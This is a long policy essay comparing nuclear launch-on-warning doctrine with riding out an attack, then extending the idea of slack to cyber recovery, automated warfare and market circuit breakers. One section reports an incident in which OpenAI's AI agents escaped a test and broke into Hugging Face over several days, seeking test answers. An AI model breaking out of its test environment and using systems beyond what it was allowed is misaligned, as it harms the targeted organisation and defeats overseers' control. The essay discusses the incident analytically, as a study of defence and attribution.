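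Leaders who may die in an attack can delegate the decision to retaliate to people or to machines. A captain or general can question a situation that makes no sense, but can also disobey, either by launching without orders or by refusing to launch. The Soviet Union automated much of the process in Perimeter but left the last step to an officer. In *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, Blair (1993) judged that Soviet command was generally under tighter control than American command, but also vulnerable to attack. Soviet leaders' reluctance to trust their generals may therefore have made partial automation more attractive to them.

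### Automation that carries messages

Machines can help a command system survive without taking part in the decision to launch. Horowitz and colleagues list delivering orders through damaged communications as one useful application. If an explosion cuts a cable, software can try a satellite and then an aircraft without waiting for an operator. If each of three routes had an independent 40 percent chance of working, trying all of them would raise the chance of delivery to 78 percent.

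Engineers can limit the harm from a fault by keeping the relay separate from the codes, so that it can forward a coded order but not write one. A faulty relay may then lose or delay a real order, but it cannot produce a valid false one. It could still spread a human mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, and an automatic network would pass on such an error faster than anyone could correct it.

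Software could also assess damage by combining reports of explosions with a list of bases that no longer answer. But working bases with broken cables would not answer either. If a display marked them as destroyed, a surviving leader could conclude that little was left and that any retaliation had to come at once. Operators may not question the display. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars and shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq.

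These tools also depend on the same power, processors and data links that an attack would damage. Blair and colleagues add that the command system contains many commercial parts, often from foreign suppliers. The military cannot certify that these parts are free of malicious code, but grants waivers to use them. A hidden fault can disable every copy of a program at once. In 2007, a software error caused eight F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line.

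Nobody can test a rerouting program in a real nuclear war, so keeping it small helps. NASA's engineers painstakingly eliminated known errors from the space shuttle's software, but it had only about 500,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million for the F-35 fighter. Software that only forwards short messages could be far simpler than either. Operators would still need to practise sending orders by hand over the slower routes in case the software failed.

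## Riding out an attack as doctrine, and what states have done

A government whose weapons and command network would survive an attack can wait and still retaliate. But its war plans may work only if it launches within minutes, and its officers may have practised little besides launching that quickly. A leader who wants to wait then has to overrule the plan in the middle of a crisis.

### What a real plan to wait requires

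The choice of targets matters most. A loaded missile silo is worth hitting only before its missile is launched, but a refinery or power station can still be hit the next day. Blair and colleagues would therefore remove opposing nuclear forces from the American target list and aim retaliation at leadership sites and the economy. They count 445 aim points for such a plan, compared with 905 for one that includes nuclear forces.

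The surviving force also has to be able to do the damage the plan demands. Blair and colleagues assume that conventional and cyber weapons could cover 30 percent of the aim points. With one nuclear warhead for each remaining aim point, the shorter list would take about 310 warheads and the longer one about 630. They would keep submarines at sea carrying 384 warheads for the shorter list or 640 for the longer one. A fairly small fleet could therefore cover either list after an attack, but many of the silos on the longer list would be empty by then.

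Riding out an attack is much less compatible with a goal of destroying most of an opponent's nuclear forces. Suppose a plan requires destroying 80 percent of them and assigns one warhead to each target, with a 90 percent chance of success. Then 89 percent of the warheads have to survive. A force that had lost half of its warheads could still wreck the opponent's economy, but it would destroy only 45 percent of the targets. If the opponent has already fired more than a fifth of its weapons, no response can destroy 80 percent of them. Planners with such a goal have a reason to strike first or, failing that, to launch on warning.

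Exercises have to include waiting, because people under pressure tend to do what they have rehearsed. Blair's missile crew knew the launch-on-warning procedure by heart, but presidents have hardly practised it. Von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, mentions an October 1977 exercise meant to train the president in the launch-on-warning decision, and thinks it may be the only one ever held. A rehearsal for riding out an attack would have to last much longer and include broken communications, missing officials and an order sent the next day.

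Carnegie Endowment's *Proportionate Deterrence* (2021), a model for an official review of nuclear policy, gives top priority to command links that can survive an attack. It also discusses Winnefeld's delayed launch order and warns that the president might be dead or cut off before he could cancel it. Soviet planners dropped a similar arrangement for Perimeter partly for that kind of reason. Requiring a second order before launch would avoid this problem, but someone with authority would have to be alive to send it.

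### How launch under attack entered the American war plan

By 1968, Strategic Air Command was interested in launching its missiles on warning of an attack. Its planners worried that the Soviets would explode submarine-launched warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from launching. According to records published by the National Security Archive, they considered "fire on warning" the best military answer but politically unacceptable.

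Civilian officials disagreed about launch on warning for the next decade. Paul Nitze, who later warned of the window of vulnerability, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but thought that vulnerable missiles might force the United States into it. In 1975 Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, two of President Ford's senior advisers, preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, and Scowcroft saw no harm in appearing irrational. The Air Force planned to demonstrate launch on warning by firing a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the demonstration.

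In 1978 a Pentagon study concluded that a credible option to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence but was no substitute for modernizing the missile force. If communications with the president failed, someone would have to transfer authority within minutes to a successor who already understood the warning system. The study also argued that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

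Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported the option for its deterrent effect. A targeting review that he had begun to implement described it as an interim measure, with a version using only land-based missiles due in 1981 or 1982. War planners included it in their plans earlier, from 1 October 1979.

Odom objected a week later in a memo to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show whether the missiles were under attack. The option would hit some conventional forces as well as the empty silos, and could provoke a major Soviet response. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions could destroy many of the warheads that followed. Odom wanted Brown to withdraw the option, but the memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

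The false alarm at NORAD a month later only partly supported Odom's first objection, because the satellites and radars had correctly detected nothing. His objection to the targets is stronger because it would hold even if the warning were perfect.

During the 1980s, planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option. Strategic Air Command had persuaded Brown that land-based missiles alone could not achieve the war plan's objectives. Submarines at sea were in no danger from an attack on the silos, so planners cannot have added their missiles to save them. The option had become a way to carry out a large part of the war plan quickly.

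It was doubtful that the command system could do this. A 1981 Pentagon study of an attack beginning with submarine missiles found that the strikes on command sites would come only three and a half minutes after the first launch. It rated the probability of "assured execution" as "extremely low".

President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, NSDD-13, still left open the possibility of launch on warning. The United States was not to rely on it in an "irrevocable manner", but it was to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. The directive also required the military to be ready to launch bombers on warning, since they could turn back.

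### American policy since the Cold War

General Butler, who led Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, said in a 1998 interview quoted by von Hippel that the command had become obsessed with a requirement to destroy 80 percent of an adversary's nuclear forces. He said its planners realized they could not be sure of meeting the requirement if the president rode out an attack, and then built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Butler was by then a prominent critic of nuclear weapons, but the earlier decision to add submarines to the option fits his account.

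Attempts to change the policy from above have mostly failed. In 1994 Ashton Carter, then an assistant defence secretary, asked officials working on a nuclear review to consider eliminating the land-based missiles. The Joint Staff objected strongly, someone leaked a letter of protest to a Senate committee, and a group of generals reprimanded him. He did not return to the issue, even after he became defence secretary. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch. Barack Obama called explicitly for reducing the role of launch under attack in American planning. Neither changed how quickly the missiles could launch. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

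The Biden administration said in 2022 that the United States does not rely on launch under attack. This is probably true, because US submarines can respond without it. But a state with a credible response can still have a war plan whose main targets must be struck quickly. Von Hippel thinks the statement would help a president who knows the nuclear debate resist pressure to launch, but not one who is new to it.

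In 2026 the Trump administration began a "nuclear strategy review" instead of another formal posture review. On 5 August, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of Strategic Command, previewed its results. NBC News reported the same day that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation, which means destroying an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes this change. It argues that the damage limitation requirement has led to larger arsenals for decades and given Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis.

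Dropping damage limitation would remove the best military reason for launching quickly, but the review may not go that far. Colby reportedly wants to reduce the importance of damage limitation without necessarily eliminating it. He and Correll mainly promised more limited nuclear options for regional wars, and they confirmed that official U.S. policy on when to use nuclear weapons will stay the same. Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports no change to launch under attack.

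Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles, which would give a president another reason to launch them before an attack lands. It has also funded reopening missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines, a change that would not add to the pressure to launch early.

### The deterrence case for keeping the option

In 1970, before he became defence secretary, Brown argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Garwin, who doubted that a Soviet first strike would work, also saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence.

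Costlow (2024), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute, argues in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* that an attacker who fires at silos could use thousands of warheads and destroy no missiles, because the missiles might already have launched. Lowther and Williams add in *War on the Rocks* that the United States has the option to launch before the warheads land but no doctrine of doing so, and that an attacker who fears such a launch must try to destroy everything at once.

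Von Hippel replies that if 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea do not deter an attacker, a policy of launching the silo missiles will not either. His figure seems to include submarines in port, but his point holds even for the 570 to 710 warheads that are probably at sea. An attacker that destroyed every American missile in its silo would still face those warheads. Launching the silo missiles before they were hit would add 400 more, but it is hard to imagine a leader who would be deterred only by that addition.

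The option could matter more to an attacker who believed it had found the submarines or could cut them off from their commanders, because firing the silo missiles early would then be the main retaliation left. That would be serious, and nobody can rule it out for the next half century. The possibility justifies some insurance, but the value of that insurance depends on how much the option raises the risk of war by mistake.

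Costlow thinks this risk is well controlled. Launch centres can send orders that block a launch, crews can use locks and safety pins, and the Air Force studies how an unauthorized launch might happen. Von Hippel answers that he worries about an authorized launch in response to a false warning. None of those safeguards checks whether an order from the president is a mistake. The Pentagon has said that its alert system puts "surety over speed", but von Hippel cites Blair's report that warning crews were fired in two cases for taking eight minutes to cancel a false alarm instead of the required three. If the report is accurate, crews had good reason to think that speed came first.

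A president who decided to wait would reduce the danger and keep much of the deterrent effect, because an attacker would still fear that the United States might launch before its missiles were hit. In 1975 RAND analysts recommended developing the ability to launch quickly for its deterrent value, but they thought saving the missiles was not important enough to require using it. If Lowther and Williams are right that only de-alerting could prove the option was gone, Russia could never be certain of catching the missiles in their silos, even if a president adopted a policy of waiting.

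The deterrence case therefore supports having missiles that can be launched quickly, but not a war plan that depends on launching them quickly or advisers who press the president to launch. Uncertainty also carries risks in a crisis. K. Wayne Smith, a White House official who commented on Brown's 1970 argument, feared that launch on warning would encourage one side or the other to act rashly, much as in Schelling's model of two sides with unreliable warning.

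### De-alerting

A policy of waiting is easy to reverse, and officers who disagree with it can still recommend a launch. De-alerting makes a fast launch physically impossible. About 95 percent of the 400 Minuteman missiles are ready to fire at any time. Blair and colleagues propose switching off the launch circuits inside the silos, so that maintenance crews would have to go in to turn them back on. The Air Force could also remove the warheads and store them elsewhere, such as in the 50 empty silos in Montana. On submarines, crews could remove the devices that let electricity reach the charges that push missiles from their tubes. Each step is meant to take 24 to 72 hours to reverse.

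They would also seek an agreement with Russia that leaves each side with 200 to 250 warheads on alert after seven years, no more than 100 of them on land-based missiles. Units could take turns on alert. The long-term goal is to take everything off alert, which they think the United States could safely do alone.

The Pentagon's main objection is that a crisis would start a race to put weapons back on alert. Each side would see the other's crews at work and might think they were preparing to attack, and the faster side might be tempted to strike while it was ahead. Blair and colleagues answer that being ahead is worthless if the other side can still retaliate a day or more later with weapons the attacker cannot destroy.

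Their answer is persuasive for the United States and Russia, as long as their submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. It is less persuasive for a country with one or two vulnerable submarines, because a few hours' lead could decide whether it had anything left. The American silo missiles would also be more exposed, since Russia could then attack them in rounds. The United States may be able to tolerate that loss, because a de-alerted missile gives the president no reason to hurry.

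Von Hippel has given up on changing how the Pentagon operates the missiles and wants to get rid of them. He hopes cost overruns and delays will persuade Congress to cancel their replacement. Eliminating the missiles would remove the pressure to launch them quickly, but an attacker would also need at least 400 fewer warheads. The remaining American forces are concentrated at a few bases when they are not at sea or in the air, so the country would depend even more on its submarines.

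### How other nuclear states would respond to a warning

Six nuclear states illustrate how loosely survivability and waiting go together.

| State | Forces most likely to survive | Missiles in silos | Policy or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines at sea | 400 | Keeps an option to launch before impact |
| Russia | Submarines and dispersed mobile missiles | Yes | Can launch on warning or after an attack |
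| China | Dispersed mobile missiles and submarines | More than 100 in new fields | Pledges no first use, but seems to be moving towards launch on warning |
| Britain | At least one submarine at sea | None | Normally needs 24 to 72 hours to fire |
| France | At least one submarine at sea | None | Readiness may be similar to Britain's |
| India | A few submarines, not always at sea | None known | Pledges no first use |

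Britain comes closest to a doctrine of riding out an attack. It has no land-based missiles to save, its submarines are not ready to fire within minutes, and the prime minister's letters are meant for use if the government has been destroyed. Blair and colleagues say only that French submarines "may operate similarly". An attack could still destroy either country's submarines in port, but launching missiles from the submarine at sea would not save them.

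By the early 1970s, Soviet planners had considered striking first, launching on warning, and retaliating after an attack. They doubted that a first strike could destroy the widely dispersed American forces, and their warning of an attack was poor, so the remaining option was to ride out an attack and then retaliate.

During Carter's presidency, American intelligence reported that up to 70 percent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. American analysts saw this as evidence that launch on warning had become feasible. But Podvig told the National Security Archive that Soviet missiles could launch two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike, including a 90-second pause and 60 seconds for the launch. Fast missiles were therefore also useful to a force that planned to ride out an attack, so their speed is weak evidence of Soviet doctrine.

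Russia now has better warning systems, and President Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that it would launch a counter-strike on warning. According to Blair and colleagues, the president would have two to four minutes to decide after ground radars detected the missiles, and commanders in Moscow could then fire the silo missiles in 20 seconds. Russia keeps this option even though it also has submarines, mobile missiles and Perimeter.

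India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first rules out starting a nuclear war, but it is often confused with a promise to ride out an attack. A government with such a pledge could still launch on warning and argue that its opponent had started the war. If the warning was false, the government would have broken its pledge by mistake.

### China's move towards early-warning counterstrike

China makes the same pledge, and for decades it planned to retaliate only after an attack. American reports now describe a move towards "early-warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. Oliwier Gorgoń (2026), in Defence24's *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of this change than its growing number of warheads. That is reasonable, because a country can build warheads for either doctrine,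 but launching on warning requires satellites or radars that detect an attack, leaders who can respond within minutes, and missiles that already carry their warheads.

The number of China's warheads has grown quickly, though perhaps not in the past two years. The Pentagon estimated that China had 200 to 250 in 2020 and a little over 600 in 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, with more in production. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. If it has about 600 now, it would have to add about 100 a year to get there, roughly its average rate from 2020 to 2024.

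China's new silos are more relevant to the doctrine. Avaz's *Kina gradi nuklearnu silu bez presedana, raspoređuje više od 100 raketa*, a Bosnian newspaper article based on a Reuters report, describes a draft Pentagon report that says China has probably put more than 100 DF-31 missiles into three new silo fields near Mongolia. The missiles use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before firing. Putting missiles where an attacker can find them makes more sense if China can launch them before they are hit.

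Silos can also help a country that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of 100 loaded silos, it would use 200 warheads that it could not then use against China's mobile missiles. China's silos are therefore consistent with a move to launch on warning, but do not prove it. Evidence that China keeps warheads on the missiles in its silos in peacetime would be more convincing, since it was long thought to store most of its warheads separately.

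The Pentagon's figures also warrant some caution. Deccan Herald's *India Must Read China’s Military Buildup Beyond Pentagon View* compares the final report with the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* series, which warned of immense Soviet capabilities even as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The report also helps to justify American military spending. But the independent estimate of China's warheads is close to the Pentagon's, so the report is more likely to exaggerate China's intentions than its warhead count.

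Chinese officials reject such reports as attempts to smear China and mislead other countries. The embassy in Washington said China follows a defensive nuclear strategy and keeps its forces at the minimum level required for national security. China has also repeated its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. These statements are consistent with the reported change, because a government could hold to all of them and still plan to launch when it detected an attack.

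Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape nuclear relations between China and the United States, more than deliberate strategy does. Early-warning counterstrike could easily widen those gaps. Chinese leaders might see it as protecting their ability to retaliate, while American planners might see a risk that China would launch on a false alarm. In August, Colby came close to accepting that neither country can disarm the other. That might reassure Beijing if American targeting changed to match. The Carnegie Endowment, in its model review, doubted that China or Russia would trust even an American no-first-use pledge while the forces and missile defences they fear remained in place.

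### Why survivable forces have not been enough

Survivable forces alone have not led states to plan on waiting out an attack. The United States did not give up fast launch once its submarines could hide, and China has not been getting slower to launch as its forces became harder to destroy. The Soviet Union and China both planned to wait partly because they lacked good warning systems, and both seem to have moved towards faster launch as those systems improved.

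A government seems to want a fast launch when it has both a warning system and valuable missiles at known locations. Britain hosts one of the radars that the American system uses, but it has no missiles in silos to save and does not need to respond in minutes.

A vulnerable command system also pushes leaders to act early, and Blair's evidence suggests that this pressure mattered in the United States. But the 1981 study shows that a command system too weak to survive an attack may also be too slow to launch during one. Britain, which also feared losing its leaders, responded by having the prime minister write letters of instruction to submarine commanders. Command weakness helps explain why governments worry about waiting, but it does not determine how they respond.

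Damage goals explain the American case better. They explain why launch under attack includes submarines, and why there was the pressure Butler described when the United States could already retaliate on an enormous scale. They explain much less about China, which has about 600 warheads and could hardly plan to destroy most of the American arsenal. Its leaders have more reason to fear for their own forces, because American missiles are accurate and American requirements include destroying opposing weapons before they launch.

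The same fear plays a smaller part in Washington. Lowther and Williams want to keep the launch option partly as a hedge against a breakthrough in submarine detection. They also complain that the current modernization programme will not deliver the survivable forces they want. A government that keeps buying silo missiles cannot easily justify fast launch as a temporary measure, which is how Brown's Pentagon described it in 1979.

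Bureaucratic resistance better explains why the option has lasted than why it began. The military services defended it in 1994, and later presidents who disliked it left it in place. But officials also had serious arguments for it, so its survival does not show that they were only protecting their institutions.

Six countries that differ in size, geography and alliances are too few to separate these causes with confidence. The current American review may provide better evidence. If the Pentagon drops damage limitation and then relaxes the readiness of its silo missiles, Butler's explanation will look stronger. If it drops damage limitation but keeps the missiles just as ready, the belief in deterrence or institutional habit must explain more of that readiness.

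## Slack in machine-speed fighting, cyber defence and markets

Survivable forces give a nuclear state slack, which is time to wait, check and decide without losing what it needs to protect itself. Slack is scarce in machine-speed competition, where the advantage goes to systems that act faster than people can review their actions.

An actor can build some kinds of slack alone. A company that keeps copies of its data where no intruder can reach them can take its time after an attack, whatever the attacker does. Other kinds require a rule that binds everyone. A trader who waits a second before every order loses business to faster traders unless the exchange makes everyone wait.

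### Absorbing a cyber attack

Waiting before responding seems risky in cyber defence. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. According to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), one intruder began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but even the average leaves little time for people to discuss a response.

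The average is close to the flight time of an intercontinental missile, but the defender's first move is much less dangerous. Software can disconnect a suspicious computer, and someone can reconnect it an hour later if the alarm was false. Suppose a mistaken disconnection costs $500 in lost work, while leaving a real intruder connected costs an extra $500,000. The threshold calculation used earlier for missile warnings then implies that the software should disconnect the computer whenever the alarm has more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. Bombers can take off on weak evidence for the same reason.

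Fast defences can do a lot of damage if one fault affects all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but airlines and hospitals needed days to recover. An organisation that automates containment therefore also needs a way to recover from damage caused by its own defences.

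Recovery is the closest thing in cyber defence to riding out an attack. An organisation isolates parts of its network to limit what an intruder can reach, keeps backups offline, holds spare machines, and rehearses rebuilding its systems. Federal News Network's *The new cyber deterrent isn't a weapon, it's cyber recovery* (2026) compares this resilience with the nuclear triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, but notes that the triad is meant to prevent a first strike by guaranteeing retaliation, while cyber resilience assumes that some attacks will succeed. Recovery can deter extortionists without punishing them, because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay, but it does not discourage spies.

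The shipping company Maersk shows how much recovery can achieve, and how close it can come to failing. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped most of its computers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while the company handled about 80 percent of its normal volume by hand. Maersk put the loss at $250 million to $300 million. Roughly 150 servers held copies of the records of who could log in to what, but they constantly copied one another, and the malware wiped nearly all of them. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

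Recovery can also take far longer. After a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of such events, put the damage to the British economy at £1.9 billion, much of it borne by suppliers. These two cases suggest that even a well-resourced company should plan for an outage of weeks, though they are too few to establish a typical recovery time. The spare capacity has to extend to suppliers too, since a small firm with one large customer may run out of money before that customer reopens.

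A backup also has to be older than the intrusion. If an intruder has been inside for five days, yesterday's copy may contain whatever the intruder left behind. A company that keeps daily copies for a week can recover cleanly only from intrusions it discovers within a week of their start.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's own systems.

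That is an average of fewer than three actions a minute over four and a half days. The agents worked at machine speed, but the attack as a whole was slow enough for people to interrupt, if they had known about it. AI-assisted monitoring eventually raised the alarm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that a warning had taken too long to reach a person.

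By 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face had closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It used AI to analyse the attack records in hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked much of that work, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers. A recovery plan is weaker if it depends on an outside supplier's permission, and the company advises others to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

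The company recovered without knowing who had attacked it. On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. A government determined to hit back in the first week would have had to guess who had attacked it, and might well have blamed a foreign state for an American company's runaway test. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker also emerged as a key need there.

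An organisation therefore has to contain an intrusion within minutes, but it can spend days deciding whom to hold responsible before any retaliation, provided that it can keep working in the meantime. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence about harsher attacks, because the agents were looking for answers to a test and apparently took care not to break things.

### When recovery is not enough

Waiting is safe if the first blow does limited damage and the victim can repair that damage afterwards. Theft of medical records or weapon designs fails the second condition, because the victim cannot make them secret again. A stolen password is different, since a company can replace it and make the old one worthless. Backups don't help against theft, because the thief still has a copy. The only slack comes from measures taken beforehand, such as dividing up the data, encrypting it, or not keeping it.

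An attack on the means of response could fail the first condition. In testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warned that artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that would disable the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. Even if this capability existed, the victim could still retaliate with missiles or aircraft, unless the attack also disabled the systems that command them. The scenario is therefore most worrying for states whose conventional and nuclear forces share communications links.

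In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson and Horton recommend both strengthening critical infrastructure and integrating AI responsibly into cyber defences. The two complement each other because fast containment keeps the loss small enough to recover from, and being able to recover means the containment software does not have to be perfect.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that such preparation is also a competitive advantage. He expects accidents and misuse to recur as AI spreads, and thinks that firms and nations that cope well with them could overtake the early leaders, since even modest advantages compound. But catching up may take a long time. Suppose a fast adopter gains 10 percent a year from AI and loses 4 percent to accidents, while a careful one gains 8 percent and loses 1 percent. If the fast adopter starts 20 percent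 ahead, the careful one needs about 19 years to catch up. Jackson's argument is much stronger if accidents are occasionally disastrous, because a single disaster could wipe out the lead.

### Whether slower armies lose

Many military writers doubt that an army can safely be so patient. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected algorithms to push the pace of war to "machine speed". Horowitz and colleagues explain that an autonomous aircraft might win more engagements because it reacts faster to air defences and enemy aircraft, and that a force of such machines might then carry out whole operations faster than its opponent can follow. Some Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which people can no longer keep up.

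The argument is convincing for single engagements. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 30 kilometres from a ship arrives in 100 seconds, and one three times as fast arrives in about half a minute. A crew that approves each shot cannot cope with twenty of them, so warships have long had automatic defensive modes. A mistaken shot does far more harm than a mistaken disconnection, as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but the ship has no slower way to survive.

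A campaign is different, because numbers can make up for speed. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of this during the First World War. If every unit on each side can aim at the enemy's units, a force's fighting strength is roughly

strength = rate of effective fire × (number of units)²

If autonomy doubles the rate at which one side destroys targets, the slower side can match 100 autonomous units with about 141 of its own, because 141 squared is about twice 100 squared. That is expensive, but a larger country could afford it.

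In the same model, if the slower side holds half of its 141 units in reserve and the faster side meets the halves one after the other, the faster side destroys both and still has about 71 of its 100 units. Spreading a force out protects it from a first blow but weakens it in battle, unless it can gather again before the enemy attacks the separate parts. Splitting a force weakens it much less if it is hidden and the enemy can only fire into an area and hope to hit something, because strength then grows in proportion to numbers instead of their square.

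So a slower army depends on staying hidden, and Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI is making that harder. He lists aircraft carriers, satellites, aircraft, submarines, leadership groups and many missiles as targets that used to survive by moving and can now be tracked. He illustrates this with an American car insurer whose phone app records where customers drive, how hard they accelerate and how many left turns they make. From this the insurer can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

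The comparison is suggestive, but it exaggerates how easy the task is. The insurer's customers agree to install the app in return for a discount. Soldiers can leave their phones behind, although Bracken counts phone hacking among the new tools. His list also includes targets that differ greatly in how hard they are to find. A satellite follows a predictable orbit and an aircraft carrier is hard to disguise, but the evidence suggests that missile submarines will stay hidden for some time. Bracken also writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy or counter it. A country that can absorb an early defeat and adapt may therefore do better than one that relies entirely on being faster at the start.

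Not every country can absorb a first blow. A large state can give up ground while it mobilizes, but a small one may lose its capital within days, leaving its reserves with nothing to defend. Because the first blow is neither limited nor recoverable for such a state, it has a strong case for automating. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore calls for the United States to develop ways of countering AI-enabled forces as well as greater resilience.

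A nuclear state losing a fast conventional war can also threaten nuclear use. Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders could move towards nuclear escalation if they fear losing quickly, or fear falling so far behind the fighting that they cannot tell when defeat is near. Conventional reserves reduce that danger because they let a government lose a battle without fearing that it has lost the war. Automation can also help, because software that sorts sensor data faster may reassure leaders that no surprise attack is under way.

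The claim that slower forces will lose holds for missile defence and for states without depth or reserves. It is much weaker for large states. It doesn't apply to decisions such as whether to bomb a command post or cross a border, which don't have to be made in seconds, so a military can let machines shoot down missiles while people decide whether to widen the war.

That division works less well if both sides automate. Horowitz and colleagues note that acting faster may give one side's leaders more time, but that the net effect could be harmful if both sides react at machine speed. Two automated forces could exchange several rounds of fire before anyone understood how the fighting began. Neither government can solve this by slowing down alone, because its units would become easier targets.

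### The Flash Crash

Stock and futures exchanges have more experience than armies with slowing down everyone at once. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4 percent that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the fall to an investment firm's sale of 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

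The firm used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This rapid reselling raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had appeared.

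At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. Nobody could sell during the pause, so traders lost nothing by waiting, and buyers had time to notice that the price was low.

Pauses by individual firms had the opposite effect. Many had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too fast, which protected each firm but took buyers out of the market when buyers were most needed. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

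Analysts still disagree about the causes. The Chicago exchange disputed the emphasis on a single seller. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including some on that day. One successful pause doesn't prove that prices would have kept falling without it.

American exchanges now pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too fast, and stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. A badly designed halt can create the haste it is meant to prevent, as China found in January 2016. That month it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Once prices had dropped 5 percent, investors had a strong reason to sell before the market closed, much as a leader with exposed missiles has a reason to fire before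 they are hit. On 7 January trading ended about half an hour after it began, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

### Making a millisecond worthless

A halt interrupts a panic, but it doesn't change the daily reward for being slightly faster. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace that reward to exchanges handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if everyone learns at the same moment of public news that changes a share's value, the first order to arrive gets any share still on offer at the old price. They measured how long such opportunities lasted between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that follow the same index. As traders kept paying for faster connections, the typical duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the typical profit hardly changed.

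Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes all trades at the single price where supply meets demand. Arriving earlier within the interval brings no advantage.

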